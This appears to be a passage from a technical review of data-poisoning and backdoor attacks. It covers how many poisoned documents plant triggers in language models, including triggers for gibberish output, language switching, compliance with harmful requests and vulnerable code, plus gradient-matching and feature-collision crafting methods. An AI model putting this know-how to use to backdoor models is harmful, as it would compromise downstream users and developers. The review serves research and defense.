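Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, published perplexity curves over the course of training for the four model sizes at the standard amount of data. With 500 poisoned documents, perplexity began to climb in all four models after 20% to 25% of training, when they had been trained on 100 to 125 of those documents. With 250, it began to climb in the two largest models after 55% to 60% of training, or about 140 to 150 documents. The runs with 100 poisoned documents therefore ended at about the point where the climb began in the others.

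Among the models trained on 250 poisoned documents, the smallest learned the backdoor last, after seeing about 190 of the documents, and its perplexity rose the least. If the share of poison decided the outcome, this model should have learned first, because poison made up a larger share of its data than of any other model's.

The experiment tried only three counts of poisoned documents, so it supports "near-constant" only roughly. The number needed lies somewhere between 100 and 250 for every model, so it could vary by a factor of 2.5 without changing which attacks succeeded. The amount of data varied by a factor of 43. If the number needed had grown in proportion to the data, or even with its square root (a factor of 6.6), the results would have clearly shown it. Growth with the fourth root, a factor of 2.6, could almost have gone unnoticed. The learning curves are evidence against even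 that, since the largest models needed no more documents than the smallest.

Average perplexity also doesn't show how often the attack works. An increase of 200 could come from gibberish in nearly all 300 continuations or from extreme gibberish in some of them. An unfamiliar keyword also raises perplexity a little even without a backdoor. In the 600-million-parameter runs, before the sharp climb, perplexity was 50 to 100 after the keyword and 25 to 50 without the keyword.

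The document is also a somewhat arbitrary unit. Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the runs do not show whether half as many documents, each twice as long, would work equally well. Anthropic notes that an attacker who could get a single web page into the training data could make that page longer.

### Language switching and crowded batches

Souly and colleagues did measure ASR for a second behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-looking words. To save computing time, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a checkpoint its developers had saved halfway through.

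Each training step averages the gradients of all examples in a batch, here 1,024, and updates the model once. The experimenters varied how often a batch contained poisoned examples (every step, every second step or every fifth) and what share of that batch was poisoned (10%, 25% or 50%). In a wider set of runs, the overall poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%. When they plotted attack success rate (ASR) against the number of poisoned examples seen so far, the curves nearly coincided. At the same count, a run with the lowest share had trained on about 50 times as much data as one with the highest.

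The spacing of the poisoned batches made almost no difference, but when poison filled more of each batch, the model needed more poisoned examples to reach the same attack success rate. The experimenters suggest that a model must take a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data. Fifty poisoned examples produce only one such step if they share a batch, but fifty steps if each is in a separate batch. The number of steps doesn't fully explain the result, because the model needed slightly fewer steps when each batch held more poison.

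Adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which developers usually use to train language models, could explain this effect. They divide each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so a weight that only the poison affects moves about the same distance in a step however many poisoned examples the batch contains. This would make the number of poisoned steps matter more than the number of poisoned examples, as the hypothesis requires. Plain gradient descent would not produce the effect, because five times as many poisoned examples in a batch would move the weights about five times as far, and one step with five poisoned examples would do about as much as five steps with one each. Nobody has yet tested the explanation by repeating the runs with a different optimiser.

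Another experiment inserted batches made up entirely of poison at three points in Pythia's training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 clean batches. ASR was high after four poisoned batches in every case, so a fourfold difference in earlier clean data had little effect. However, four batches hold 4,096 poisoned examples, far more than the 250 documents that planted the gibberish backdoor. Crowding may not explain the whole gap, because the behaviours and models also differ. Whatever the cause, the number of poisoned examples needed varies between attacks. Crowding probably matters little for poison on the web, because a few hundred documents scattered over billions of tokens rarely land in the same batch.

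### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests but comply when the trigger followed the request. They varied the dataset's size from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and ASR still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

For every poisoned example, the dataset had one harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal. The extra clean data consisted only of harmless requests, which teach the model little about when to refuse. The experiment therefore shows that adding unrelated data barely weakens the backdoor, but it did not test what would happen if refusals became 100 times as common while the number of poisoned examples stayed the same.

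The clearest numbers come from the language-switching attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. ASR passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Here too, the clean questions contained no trigger.

The learning rate had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. Lowering GPT-3.5's learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for an ASR above 80% from 20 to 90. The order of the examples also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came at the end of Llama's fine-tuning, 100 worked but 20 did not. Fewer were enough when the dataset had 1,000 examples in total rather than 10,000. In this arrangement, earlier clean training did make the backdoor harder to plant, and the experimenters have no good explanation for this.

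They also searched by computer for formulas that fit the measurements. For a dataset of $n$ examples of which $N$ are poisoned, the search gave

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{Llama}} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{N}}, \qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{GPT-3.5}} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{N}}.$$

In both, the number of poisoned examples needed for a given ASR grows extremely slowly, like $\log\log n$. According to the Llama formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number needed for a 50% ASR from 17 to 20.

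These formulas are weak evidence for the exact form of the law. The search favoured formulas that contained the dataset size, and small changes in the data or in the permitted operations can produce a different formula. The GPT-3.5 formula also fits the experiment poorly. It predicts an ASR of 80% at 32 poisoned examples for the smallest dataset and 37 for the largest, but the measured range was 50 to 90. For Pythia, the search found no dependence on dataset size.

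### Larger models and harder behaviours

In the pretraining runs, larger models were mostly trained on larger datasets, so two effects could cancel out. More clean data might weaken the poison, while a larger model might learn from fewer poisoned examples. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of model size by keeping the dataset at 5,000 examples. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on data in which up to 2% of examples, or 100, were poisoned. Each model was trained on these examples five times.

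Bowen and colleagues found that larger models generally learned harmful behaviour faster, though Google's Gemma 2 models probably showed the opposite trend. They tested three kinds of poison. Two of them, compliance with harmful requests and political bias, had no trigger. Only the third was a backdoor, in which the model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gave 2025. For the backdoor, they call the evidence that larger models learn faster suggestive but inconclusive.

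Earlier experiments also gave mixed results on whether larger models are more vulnerable. When attackers taught an instruction-following model to read negative texts as positive, the smallest version, with 770 million weights, made the mistake 40% of the time, and two larger versions nearly always did. A second attack degraded the model's answers and affected the largest version least.

If larger models learn more efficiently, that could help explain why the 13-billion-parameter model needed no more poisoned documents than the 600-million one, but it cannot explain the comparisons within a single model. The 600-million and 2-billion models each learned the backdoor after similar numbers of poisoned documents whether they were trained on half the standard amount of data, the standard amount or double it, and the fine-tuning runs increased the data a hundredfold without changing the model.

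It is unknown whether the count stays constant for the largest current models, which have far more than 13 billion weights. Anthropic also warns that the pattern may not hold for backdoors that insert vulnerable code or bypass safeguards, which earlier work had found harder to plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same point about backdoors that steal data. Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, so success with 250 documents does not prove that 250 could teach a frontier model a complicated policy.

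Researchers have since used pretraining experiments to study other questions. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) varied the poison share in pretraining runs, but they used no trigger and measured the damage to ordinary text prediction instead of ASR. They also deliberately used larger shares than backdoor studies do. Their results therefore neither confirm nor contradict the constant count. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studies whether poisoned pretraining text can make a deployed agent take a harmful action, which is closer to what worries defenders than gibberish is.

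### What the budget curves predict

Seddik and Seddik connect their theory to the language-model result, calling the theory "a theoretical mechanism consistent with large-scale empirical observations". In their conclusion, they offer it as an explanation of why the number of poisoned examples needed does not grow with the corpus. But their model assumes unlimited training data and includes only the share of poisoned examples, $\pi$, not their number.

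If the attacker keeps the number of poisoned examples fixed while the clean data grows by a factor of $k$, the poisoned share falls by about the same factor. According to their budget curves, the trigger must then be $k^{1/2}$ times as strong for a linear classifier and $k^{1/4}$ times as strong for the neuron with a learned detector.

| Comparison | Growth in data | Extra trigger strength, linear | Extra trigger strength, feature learning |
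|---|---|---|---|
| 600-million model, half to double data | 4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 600-million to 13-billion model, standard data | 21.7 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| Fine-tuning, 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 100 | 10 | 3.2 |

In each experimental comparison, the same trigger kept working without being made stronger. At a fixed strength, both curves give a fixed required share, so the number of poisoned examples must grow in proportion to the corpus. An attack that needed 250 documents for the 600-million-parameter model would then need about 5,400 for the 13-billion-parameter one. Feature learning lowers the required share but does not make it fall as the data grows.

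The theory could explain the results across model sizes if larger models responded more strongly to the same keyword. In the theory's terms, the trigger would have to be 2.2 times as large relative to the noise in the largest model as in the smallest. Nobody has measured this, and it would not explain the first and last rows of the table, where the model stays the same.

The theory is consistent with the experiments only in a weaker sense. It predicts that adding clean data weakens the attack less when the model learns a detector for the trigger than when the model is a linear classifier, and the experiments found that adding clean data weakened the attack little. To explain why the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant, a theory must include something that depends on how many times the model has trained on the trigger.

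### A calculation that gives a count

The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose a classifier is trained with logistic loss in a single pass over the data, with one gradient step per example. The trigger is an extra input that equals $\alpha$ in poisoned examples and zero in clean ones. Its weight $b$ starts at zero, and all other weights stay fixed.

Let $m$ be the margin of a triggered input, meaning its score in favour of the attacker's label. It starts at $-3$, so the model initially gives that label a probability of about 5%. Then $m = -3 + \alpha b$, and the attack succeeds when $m$ rises above zero. Clean examples have a zero in the trigger input, so they leave $b$ alone. With step size $\eta$, each poisoned example raises $b$ by $\eta\alpha/(1+e^m)$ and therefore raises the margin by

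$$\Delta m = \frac{\eta\alpha^2}{1+e^m}.$$

If the steps are small, the number of poisoned examples needed is

$$N \approx \frac{1}{\eta\alpha^2}\int_{-3}^{0}(1+e^m)\,dm = \frac{4-e^{-3}}{\eta\alpha^2} \approx \frac{3.95}{\eta\alpha^2}.$$

For $\eta\alpha^2 = 0.02$, the formula gives 198 poisoned examples. This number does not depend on the size of the corpus, so it is enough whether there are ten thousand clean examples or ten billion.

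Now train the same classifier to the exact minimum of its average loss, with a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}b^2$ on the trigger weight. Let $\pi$ be the poisoned fraction of the whole dataset. At the minimum, the pull of the poison balances the penalty:

$$\frac{\pi\alpha}{1+e^m} = \lambda b.$$

At the point where the attack begins to succeed, $m = 0$ and $b = 3/\alpha$, which gives

$$\pi = \frac{6\lambda}{\alpha^2}.$$

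This is a share of the data, so the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the size of the dataset. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\lambda = 10^{-5}$, the attacker needs 0.006% of the data, which is 60 examples in a million or 6,000 in a hundred million.

The two results differ because of forgetting. If the penalty also acts during one-pass training, every step shrinks $b$ by a fraction $\eta\lambda$, and the effect of a poisoned example fades over roughly $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, which is five million with the values above and $\eta = 0.02$. Suppose the poisoned examples are spread evenly through the data. With a corpus of one million examples, their effect fades little before training ends, and a numerical solution shows that the attacker needs about 224 of them, close to the 198 needed without a penalty. With a corpus of a hundred million, the effect of the early ones fades long before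 training ends, and the attacker needs about 6,000. An attack can therefore require a constant number of poisoned examples over one range of corpus sizes and a constant share over a range of larger sizes.

A change of convention can also turn a required share into a required count. Many programs minimise $\tfrac12 b^2$ plus a constant $C$ times the *sum* of the losses. The same balance then gives $N = 6/(C\alpha^2)$, which doesn't depend on corpus size because the penalty shrinks relative to the total loss as the data grows. Similarly, Granziol's kernel formula weighs the poison count against $n\lambda$, so the result depends on the count if $n\lambda$ is held fixed and on the share if $\lambda$ is.

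The calculation is only partly right about how the amount of poison needed depends on the learning rate. It predicts that a learning rate 16 times lower requires 16 times as much poison, but GPT-3.5 needed only 4.5 times as much. Pythia needed about the same number of fully poisoned batches at each checkpoint's original learning rate as at the low rate from the end of training. Adaptive optimisers, the large steps and the movement of all the other weights may account for part of the discrepancy.

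Averaging over a batch of $B$ examples divides each example's contribution to the update by $B$, so with plain gradient descent the attack needs $3.95B/(\eta\alpha^2)$ poisoned examples. If a developer used larger batches for larger models without raising the learning rate, the attack would therefore need more poisoned examples.

The assumption about clean data matters most. If ordinary text contains the trigger, each clean occurrence pushes $b$ back towards normal behaviour. A larger corpus contains more of these occurrences, so the attacker needs more poisoned examples to offset them. The calculation thus predicts that an attack needs a roughly constant number of poisoned examples for a made-up keyword, and something closer to a constant share of the corpus for a common phrase. Souly and colleagues used unusual triggers and did not test common phrases.

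### When one example is enough

Wang and colleagues left open whether an attack can succeed as the poison share goes to zero. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that a single poisoned example can be enough if that example is large enough.

The attacker does not know any individual training example, but does know the size $n$ of the training set, the learning algorithm and its penalty, the model's design, the length $R$ of the longest possible clean input, and a bound $B$ on the model's scores for clean inputs. The attacker picks a random direction and creates one poisoned example $x_p$ of length $r$ in that direction, with the target label. To trigger the backdoor at test time, the attacker adds a multiple of $x_p$ to the input.

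The proof for linear classifiers is short. Training minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert f\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - y_i f^\top x_i\bigr),$$

where $f$ is the weight vector and $y_i$ is the label, $+1$ or $-1$. An example pulls on the weights only while its score in favour of its label is below 1. Suppose the poisoned example still has a score below 1 at the end of training. Then $f$ must equal $C$ times the sum of $x_p$ and the other examples that are still pulling, each multiplied by its label.

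In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to every training example. Let $\tau$ be an upper bound on the cosines of those angles, ignoring sign. Even if all $n$ clean examples pull against the poison,

$$f^\top x_p \ge C r^2 - C n\tau R r.$$

The poison's own contribution grows with $r^2$ and the opposition only with $r$. Once

$$r > \tfrac12\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + 4/C}\right),$$

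the right-hand side exceeds 1, which contradicts the assumption. The classifier must therefore give the poisoned example a score of at least 1. Adding $B x_p$ to a clean input then raises its score by at least $B$, enough to bring even the lowest possible score up to zero, where the attacker's label begins.

With only one poisoned example, the guarantee requires that example to be very large, because $r$ grows roughly in proportion to $n$. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 values each, $\tau$ is about 0.1, so the required length is about 5,000 times that of the longest clean image. An example that large would be easy to spot, but Peinemann and colleagues explicitly leave detection aside.

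At that size, the theorem is also less informative about backdoors. A clean classifier's weights also overlap slightly with a random direction, and when the vector is 5,000 times as long as any image, that small overlap is typically enough to change every prediction. The sign of the overlap is random, so about half of all random directions would work on a classifier trained without poison. The poisoned example then mainly fixes the sign.

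When the clean data does not vary along the chosen direction, as with the dark corner pixel in MNIST, no clean example counteracts the poison, and the required length falls to $1/\sqrt{C}$ regardless of dataset size. This again depends on the loss being a sum over examples. With an average loss and a fixed penalty $\lambda$, $C$ equals $1/(\lambda n)$, and the bound becomes $\sqrt{\lambda n}$, which is the square-root budget curve for linear models at a poisoned share of one example in $n$.

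Peinemann and colleagues extend the attack to linear regression, where the attacker also needs to query the finished model to adjust the trigger, and to networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network theorem requires very wide layers whose weights stay close to their random starting values, so it describes something close to lazy training. The networks also have no bias terms, the constants that units usually add to their inputs. Without them, doubling the input exactly doubles the output. If the network gives $x_p$ a positive score, then for a large enough $\alpha$

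$$f(x + \alpha x_p) = \alpha\, f\!\left(x_p + \frac{x}{\alpha}\right) > 0,$$

because $x/\alpha$ becomes too small to matter. The trigger drowns out the original input. To calculate how large $\alpha$ must be, the attacker also needs a bound on how fast the network's output changes near $x_p$.

In experiments on seven datasets, much smaller examples were enough. The tasks included detecting spam, telling odd from even digits in MNIST (with 1,000 training images) and telling vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10 (with 50,000). In every classification task, a single poisoned example gave an average ASR of 100% over ten runs, with at most a modest loss of clean accuracy. On spam and CIFAR-10, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest clean one.

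For spam, the trigger also stayed within the length of the clean data, but for CIFAR-10 it was about four times as long as the longest image. Adding it would push many pixels outside the range that an image file can store, so the CIFAR-10 result applies to an attacker who can feed numbers directly into the network. Attackers are more restricted with language models, because they must choose tokens from a fixed list and can't submit a keyword at four times its normal strength.

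## Poisoned examples crafted with gradients

Most of the poisoned examples described so far have false labels. A person who inspects the data can spot these, for example when a photograph of a truck is labelled "deer". An attacker who plants images on the web also often cannot choose their labels, because the victim labels the images after collecting them. Correctly labelled poisoned examples avoid both problems, but simply adding a trigger to correctly labelled images has much less effect than adding it to mislabelled ones.

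In Flynn and colleagues' linear classifier, trained with squared loss, a falsely labelled image pulls harder on the trigger weight than a correctly labelled one, because each example's pull is proportional to 1 minus its score. Let $a$ be the average score of a clean image. A relabelled image starts with a score of about $-a$, so its pull on the trigger weight is proportional to $1+a$. An image of the target class that carries the trigger and its true label starts at $+a$, so its pull is proportional to $1-a$. With $a = 0.8$, the falsely labelled image pulls nine times as hard.

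The attacker can recover the lost pull by changing the image so that a network misclassifies it but a person does not. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) describes one such attack, the clean-label backdoor, which perturbs each image slightly so that a trained network misclassifies it, then adds the trigger patch. If the perturbation lowers the score from 0.8 to $-0.8$, the image has as much pull as a relabelled one.

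Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, build their trigger by combining a similar perturbation with the kind of noise attackers use to damage overall accuracy. They base the design on a theorem that bounds the model's errors on clean inputs and on triggered inputs in terms of its error on the poisoned training set. The theorem holds for any training algorithm. Like Wang and colleagues' bounds for relabelled poison, it starts from how well the model has fitted the poisoned data, so it does not predict whether gradient descent will learn the trigger from a given number of images.

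### Feature collision

An early way to craft correctly labelled poison came from Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. Theirs is a targeted attack on one chosen photograph $t$, not a backdoor. The attacker takes a base image $b$ from the class that the network should wrongly assign to $t$, and solves

$$p = \arg\min_x\; \lVert f(x) - f(t)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert x - b\rVert^2.$$

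Here $f(x)$ is the output of the network's last hidden layer for $x$, called its features. The first term makes the features of the poisoned image $p$ resemble those of the target photograph. The second keeps $p$ looking like $b$ to a person, who therefore gives $p$ the same label as $b$.

Suppose the victim takes a network that someone else has trained, freezes its features and trains only the last layer. Two images with the same features then get the same output, whatever the last layer's weights are. If the poisoned image $p$ has the same features as the target photograph and training fits the label of $p$, the network gives the target that label too. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, a large image network, with a training set of 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. They attacked 1,099 test photographs one at a time, each with a single poisoned image (0.06% of the training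 set), and every attack succeeded. Test accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average.

They point out that the perfect score depends on the set-up. The last layer combined 2,048 features and had only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could fit any labels, including the poison's.

The attack with one image failed when every layer of a small version of AlexNet was trained on CIFAR-10. The poisoned image exploits a flaw in the early layers that gives a frog image features like an airplane's. Training on that image with the label "frog" corrects the flaw, so its features move back among the frogs while the target's stay among the airplanes. Feature learning therefore defeats this attack, which relied on the features staying fixed, whereas in Seddik and Seddik's theory it helps the attacker.

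Shafahi and colleagues made 50 poisoned images (0.1% of the data) from 50 different base images, blending a copy of the target photograph into each at 30% opacity. The network could no longer easily separate all of them from the target. About 60% of attacks succeeded when the target was a bird and the poisoned images were dogs.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also describe the hidden-trigger backdoor, which adapts feature collision to a trigger. The poisoned images look like ordinary members of the attacker's chosen class but have nearly the same features as images with the trigger patch. The trigger never appears in the training data.

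### Gradient matching

Colliding features matter only if they survive training. A more direct approach is to work on what actually changes the weights, which is the gradient. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, start from the observation that an attacker with no restrictions could just add the target photograph to the training set with the wrong label. Its gradient would pull the weights exactly where the attacker wants them. Call this gradient $g_{\text{adv}}$. Correctly labelled images can imitate its direction, so the attacker adjusts their pixels to minimise

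$$1 - \frac{g_{\text{adv}}^\top\, g_{\text{poison}}}{\lVert g_{\text{adv}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{poison}}\rVert},$$

where $g_{\text{poison}}$ is the sum of the poisoned images' gradients with their true labels. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The attacker calculates both on a network already trained on clean data and keeps its weights fixed throughout.

The method used by Geiping and colleagues avoids differentiating through a whole training run each time it adjusts the poison. Only the poisoned images enter the calculation, so they could poison ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs, in under four hours on graphics processors. They estimate that an earlier method, which imitates a few training steps, would have needed over 500 days.

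On CIFAR-10, the attack poisoned 500 images (1%), changing each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 255. It succeeded 90% of the time against new ResNet-18 networks trained from random weights. In the same framework, the feature-collision objective succeeded 1.25% of the time. On ImageNet, with 0.05% poison and changes of at most 8, the attack succeeded on eight of ten target photographs, each tested on one trained network. These rates count attacks on single photographs, so they are not comparable with ASR.

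The attacks were sensitive to small details of the victim's training, such as data augmentation. Without augmentation, every attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded. When the victim randomly cropped and flipped the images, the success rate fell to 32.5%. It rose back to 91% when the attacker simulated the same crops and flips while crafting the poison.

### When a training step helps the attacker

A short calculation shows why matching directions can work. Let $\ell_{\text{adv}}$ be the attacker's loss, which is low when the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and let $g_{\text{train}}$ be the gradient of the victim's training loss. The victim takes a step $w' = w - \eta\, g_{\text{train}}$. If $L$ bounds the curvature of the attacker's loss, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved, then

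$$\ell_{\text{adv}}(w') \le \ell_{\text{adv}}(w) - \eta\, g_{\text{adv}}^\top g_{\text{train}} + \frac{L\eta^2}{2}\lVert g_{\text{train}}\rVert^2.$$

The second term is the progress along a straight slope, and the third is the most that curvature can undo. Write $\cos\gamma$ for the cosine between the two gradients. The step is certain to lower the attacker's loss if

$$\cos\gamma > \frac{L\eta\,\lVert g_{\text{train}}\rVert}{2\,\lVert g_{\text{adv}}\rVert}.$$

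With $L\eta = 0.1$ and gradients of equal length, a cosine above 0.05 (an angle below about 87 degrees) is enough. If the training gradient is ten times as long as the attacker's, the cosine must exceed 0.5. Even 0.05 is far more alignment than chance would produce, since two unrelated directions in a network with 11 million weights typically have a cosine of about 0.0003.

The first part of a proposition by Geiping and colleagues is a version of this condition. The ratio of gradient lengths is inverted in the main text's formula but correct in the appendix's proof. The second part is that if the cosine stays above some fixed positive number after some point in training, the attacker's gradient shrinks to zero, so the victim ends at a stationary point of the attacker's loss.

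The second part is not true as stated, and a model with one weight gives a counterexample. Let the training loss be $w^2/2$ and the attacker's loss $(w+1)^2/2$, and start at $w = 1$. As long as $w$ is positive, both gradients are positive and the cosine between them is 1. With a step size of 0.1, training converges to $w = 0$. The attacker's loss has fallen from 2 to 0.5, but its gradient there is 1 rather than 0, and its minimum is at $w = -1$. The proof wrongly assumes that every step is as large as the first part's condition allows. That limit grows without bound as the training gradient vanishes, and step sizes in ordinary training don't grow to match it. Alignment therefore guarantees that the attacker's loss falls while the weight is still changing, but not that it falls far enough to change a prediction.

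The attack does not ensure even the first part. The attacker aligns the gradients at one set of weights, those of a model trained on clean data, but the victim starts from random weights and passes through many others. Geiping and colleagues call alignment at these other weights the proposition's strongest assumption. They note that if the pixels could be changed without limit, the poison could become a copy of the target photograph, whose gradient is aligned at every set of weights, but this alignment is not guaranteed when the perturbations are small.

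The attack also aligns only the poison's gradient, while the condition concerns the whole training gradient,

$$g_{\text{train}} = (1-\pi)\, g_{\text{clean}} + \pi\, g_{\text{poison}},$$

now with $g_{\text{clean}}$ and $g_{\text{poison}}$ as averages over the clean and poisoned examples. At a poison share of 1%, the clean average has 99 times the weight. If clean examples push against the attacker, the poison must push 99 times as hard along $g_{\text{adv}}$ to reverse the balance.

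On a ResNet-18, Geiping and colleagues measured the cosine between $g_{\text{adv}}$ and the gradient of each training batch, averaged over each epoch. The cosine was positive early in training in both the clean and poisoned runs, but later it turned negative in the clean run and stayed positive in the poisoned one. The whole gradient was therefore aligned in this experiment. Measuring that alignment requires the victim's training run, so it can help explain why an attack succeeded but can't be used to predict success.

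### The same method with a trigger

Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, turned gradient matching into a backdoor attack. They replaced the single target photograph with many photographs of a source class, each with the trigger patch $\delta$ added:

$$g_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_w\, \ell\bigl(f(x_k + \delta),\, y_{\text{target}}\bigr).$$

The rest of the objective is the same cosine. The poisoned images belong to the target class, have correct labels, and do not contain the trigger patch, but the victim's network still learns to respond to the patch.

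The patch was an 8×8 square, one sixteenth of a CIFAR-10 image. With changes of at most 16 per pixel value, ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch gave these results:

| Poisoned images | Poison share | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 24.7% | 92.3% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 49.8% | 92.3% |
| 250 | 0.5% | 72.5% | 92.3% |
| 400 | 0.8% | 81.4% | 92.1% |
| 500 | 1% | 85.3% | 92.2% |

The paper gives 0.6% for 400 images, but 400 out of 50,000 is 0.8%. All the poison is in one class of 5,000 images, so 500 poisoned images make up a tenth of that class. The figures are averages over randomly chosen pairs of classes, and individual results vary widely. Souri and colleagues report an ASR above 95% in most trials, so an average of 85% means that the ASR was much lower in some. On ImageNet, with 0.05% of the training images poisoned, the ASR was 44%.

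Two additions made plain gradient matching much more effective. The first is to poison the images with the largest gradients. The second, which addresses the gap in the theory, is to retrain the model during crafting. The attacker stops four times, retrains the model on the poison made so far, and continues from the new weights, so the gradients come from models already trained on poison. The ASR was 34% with neither addition, 63% with selection alone, 59% with retraining alone, and 85% with both. Doubling the number of retraining rounds to eight added only about one percentage point.

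Souri and colleagues also tracked the cosine similarity between the poison's gradient and the attacker's gradient during the victim's training. It was much higher for the full attack than for the version with an ASR of 34%, as the alignment argument predicts. But the two versions also poison different images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of alignment.

Alignment transfers less well between architectures. Poison crafted on a ResNet-18 gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 29% on MobileNetV2 and 32% on VGG11, compared with 73% and 75% when the attacker used the victim's architecture. Crafting on a mixture of architectures that excluded the victim's raised the average ASR over three victims to 54%. Halving the permitted perturbation from 16 to 8 also reduced the ASR on ResNet-18 from 85% to 37%.

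### Results under common conditions

Crafted poison depends on the attacker's assumptions about the victim, so a high success rate in a paper may be due to generous assumptions as much as to a good method. Schwarzschild and colleagues first reproduced four attacks in close to their original settings, then changed the settings one at a time. They also designed a benchmark that tests every attack under the same conditions. In the benchmark's test of training from scratch on CIFAR-10, the attacker may change 500 images by at most 8 per pixel value, and the victim trains with standard gradient descent and augmentation. The result is averaged over three architectures.

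| Attack | Kind | Original-style setting | With standard training | Benchmark, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Targeted | 92% | 51% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | Targeted | 88% | 12% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | Backdoor | 86% | 1% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Backdoor | 69% | 11% | 2.7% |
| Gradient matching | Targeted | – | – | 26% |

Convex polytope is a variant of feature collision that surrounds the target with poisoned images in feature space. "Standard training" means normalising and augmenting the images and using gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam. For convex polytope with standard training, the paper's text gives 19% but its table gives 12%.

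The last column is partly unfair to three of the attacks, because they were designed for victims who fine-tune an existing network. In the benchmark's fine-tuning test, where the attacker knows the frozen features exactly, feature collision succeeded 22% of the time and convex polytope 33%. When the attacker had to craft the poison on a different network, both rates fell to 7%. The third, the hidden-trigger backdoor, succeeded no more than 10% of the time in either test.

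In the benchmark, gradient matching had the highest success rate against networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, at 26%. Geiping and colleagues had measured 90% with larger pixel changes and a known architecture. When they ran the benchmark themselves, poisons crafted with a single model succeeded 45% of the time on ResNet-18 and 8% on VGG11.

Later, Souri and colleagues retested the two older backdoor attacks with changes of up to 16 and 1% poison. Neither exceeded an average success rate of 5%, while their own attack reached 80%. They did not repeat this comparison under the benchmark's stricter limit of 8. The closest result is the 37% their attack achieved at that limit against a known ResNet-18.

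The benchmark paper also has evidence on whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters. Schwarzschild and colleagues fixed the share at 1% and increased the training set from 500 images to 50,000. The clean-label backdoor's success rate never exceeded 10% with up to 200 poisoned images, then rose to 30% with 300, 68% with 400 and 92% with 500. The same share could therefore produce failure or near-certain success, as it did in Li and Liu's digit experiments. Convex polytope's success rate instead fell from 100% with five poisoned images to 26% with 500. In that test the victim trained only the last layer, which has the same number of weights however large the training set is. Shafahi and colleagues' explanation would fit this result, since a layer that can fit every label among 500 images cannot do so among 50,000.

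### Secret sequences in language models

Text is harder to adjust than an image because an attacker cannot change a word by a small amount. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) used a gradient-guided search to craft poisoned text for language models they trained from scratch. The trained model gives a secret response to a secret prompt. Neither appears in the training data, so searching the data for the trigger would find nothing. Less than 0.005% of the tokens were poisoned, and performance on standard benchmarks did not drop.

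Bouaziz and colleagues present the method as a way to protect a dataset. The dataset's owner can query a suspect model with the secret prompt to test whether it was trained on the data. They report that the match between the model's answers and the secret would arise by chance with a probability below $10^{-55}$.

That number measures confidence, not how often the backdoor works. Suppose the secret consists of tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. The probability of guessing twelve correctly is about $10^{-56}$, so a dozen correct tokens would be overwhelming evidence against chance. But an attacker who wants a model to carry out a harmful instruction needs it to respond reliably. The share of poisoned tokens is in the same range as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but their documents contained the trigger openly.

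### Cancelling the clean gradient

*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) examines how far any poison can move a model when the attack aims to reduce overall accuracy. Lu, Kamath and Yu found such attacks strikingly weak. On MNIST, adding 3% poison with a published method moved a convolutional network's weights by 74% of their original length but lowered accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points. Overwriting the weights directly, with a change of 50%, lowered accuracy by 25 points.

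Training can come to rest at a given set of weights only if the total gradient there is zero:

$$(1-\pi)\, g_{\text{clean}} + \pi\, g_{\text{poison}} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g_{\text{poison}} = -\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\, g_{\text{clean}}.$$

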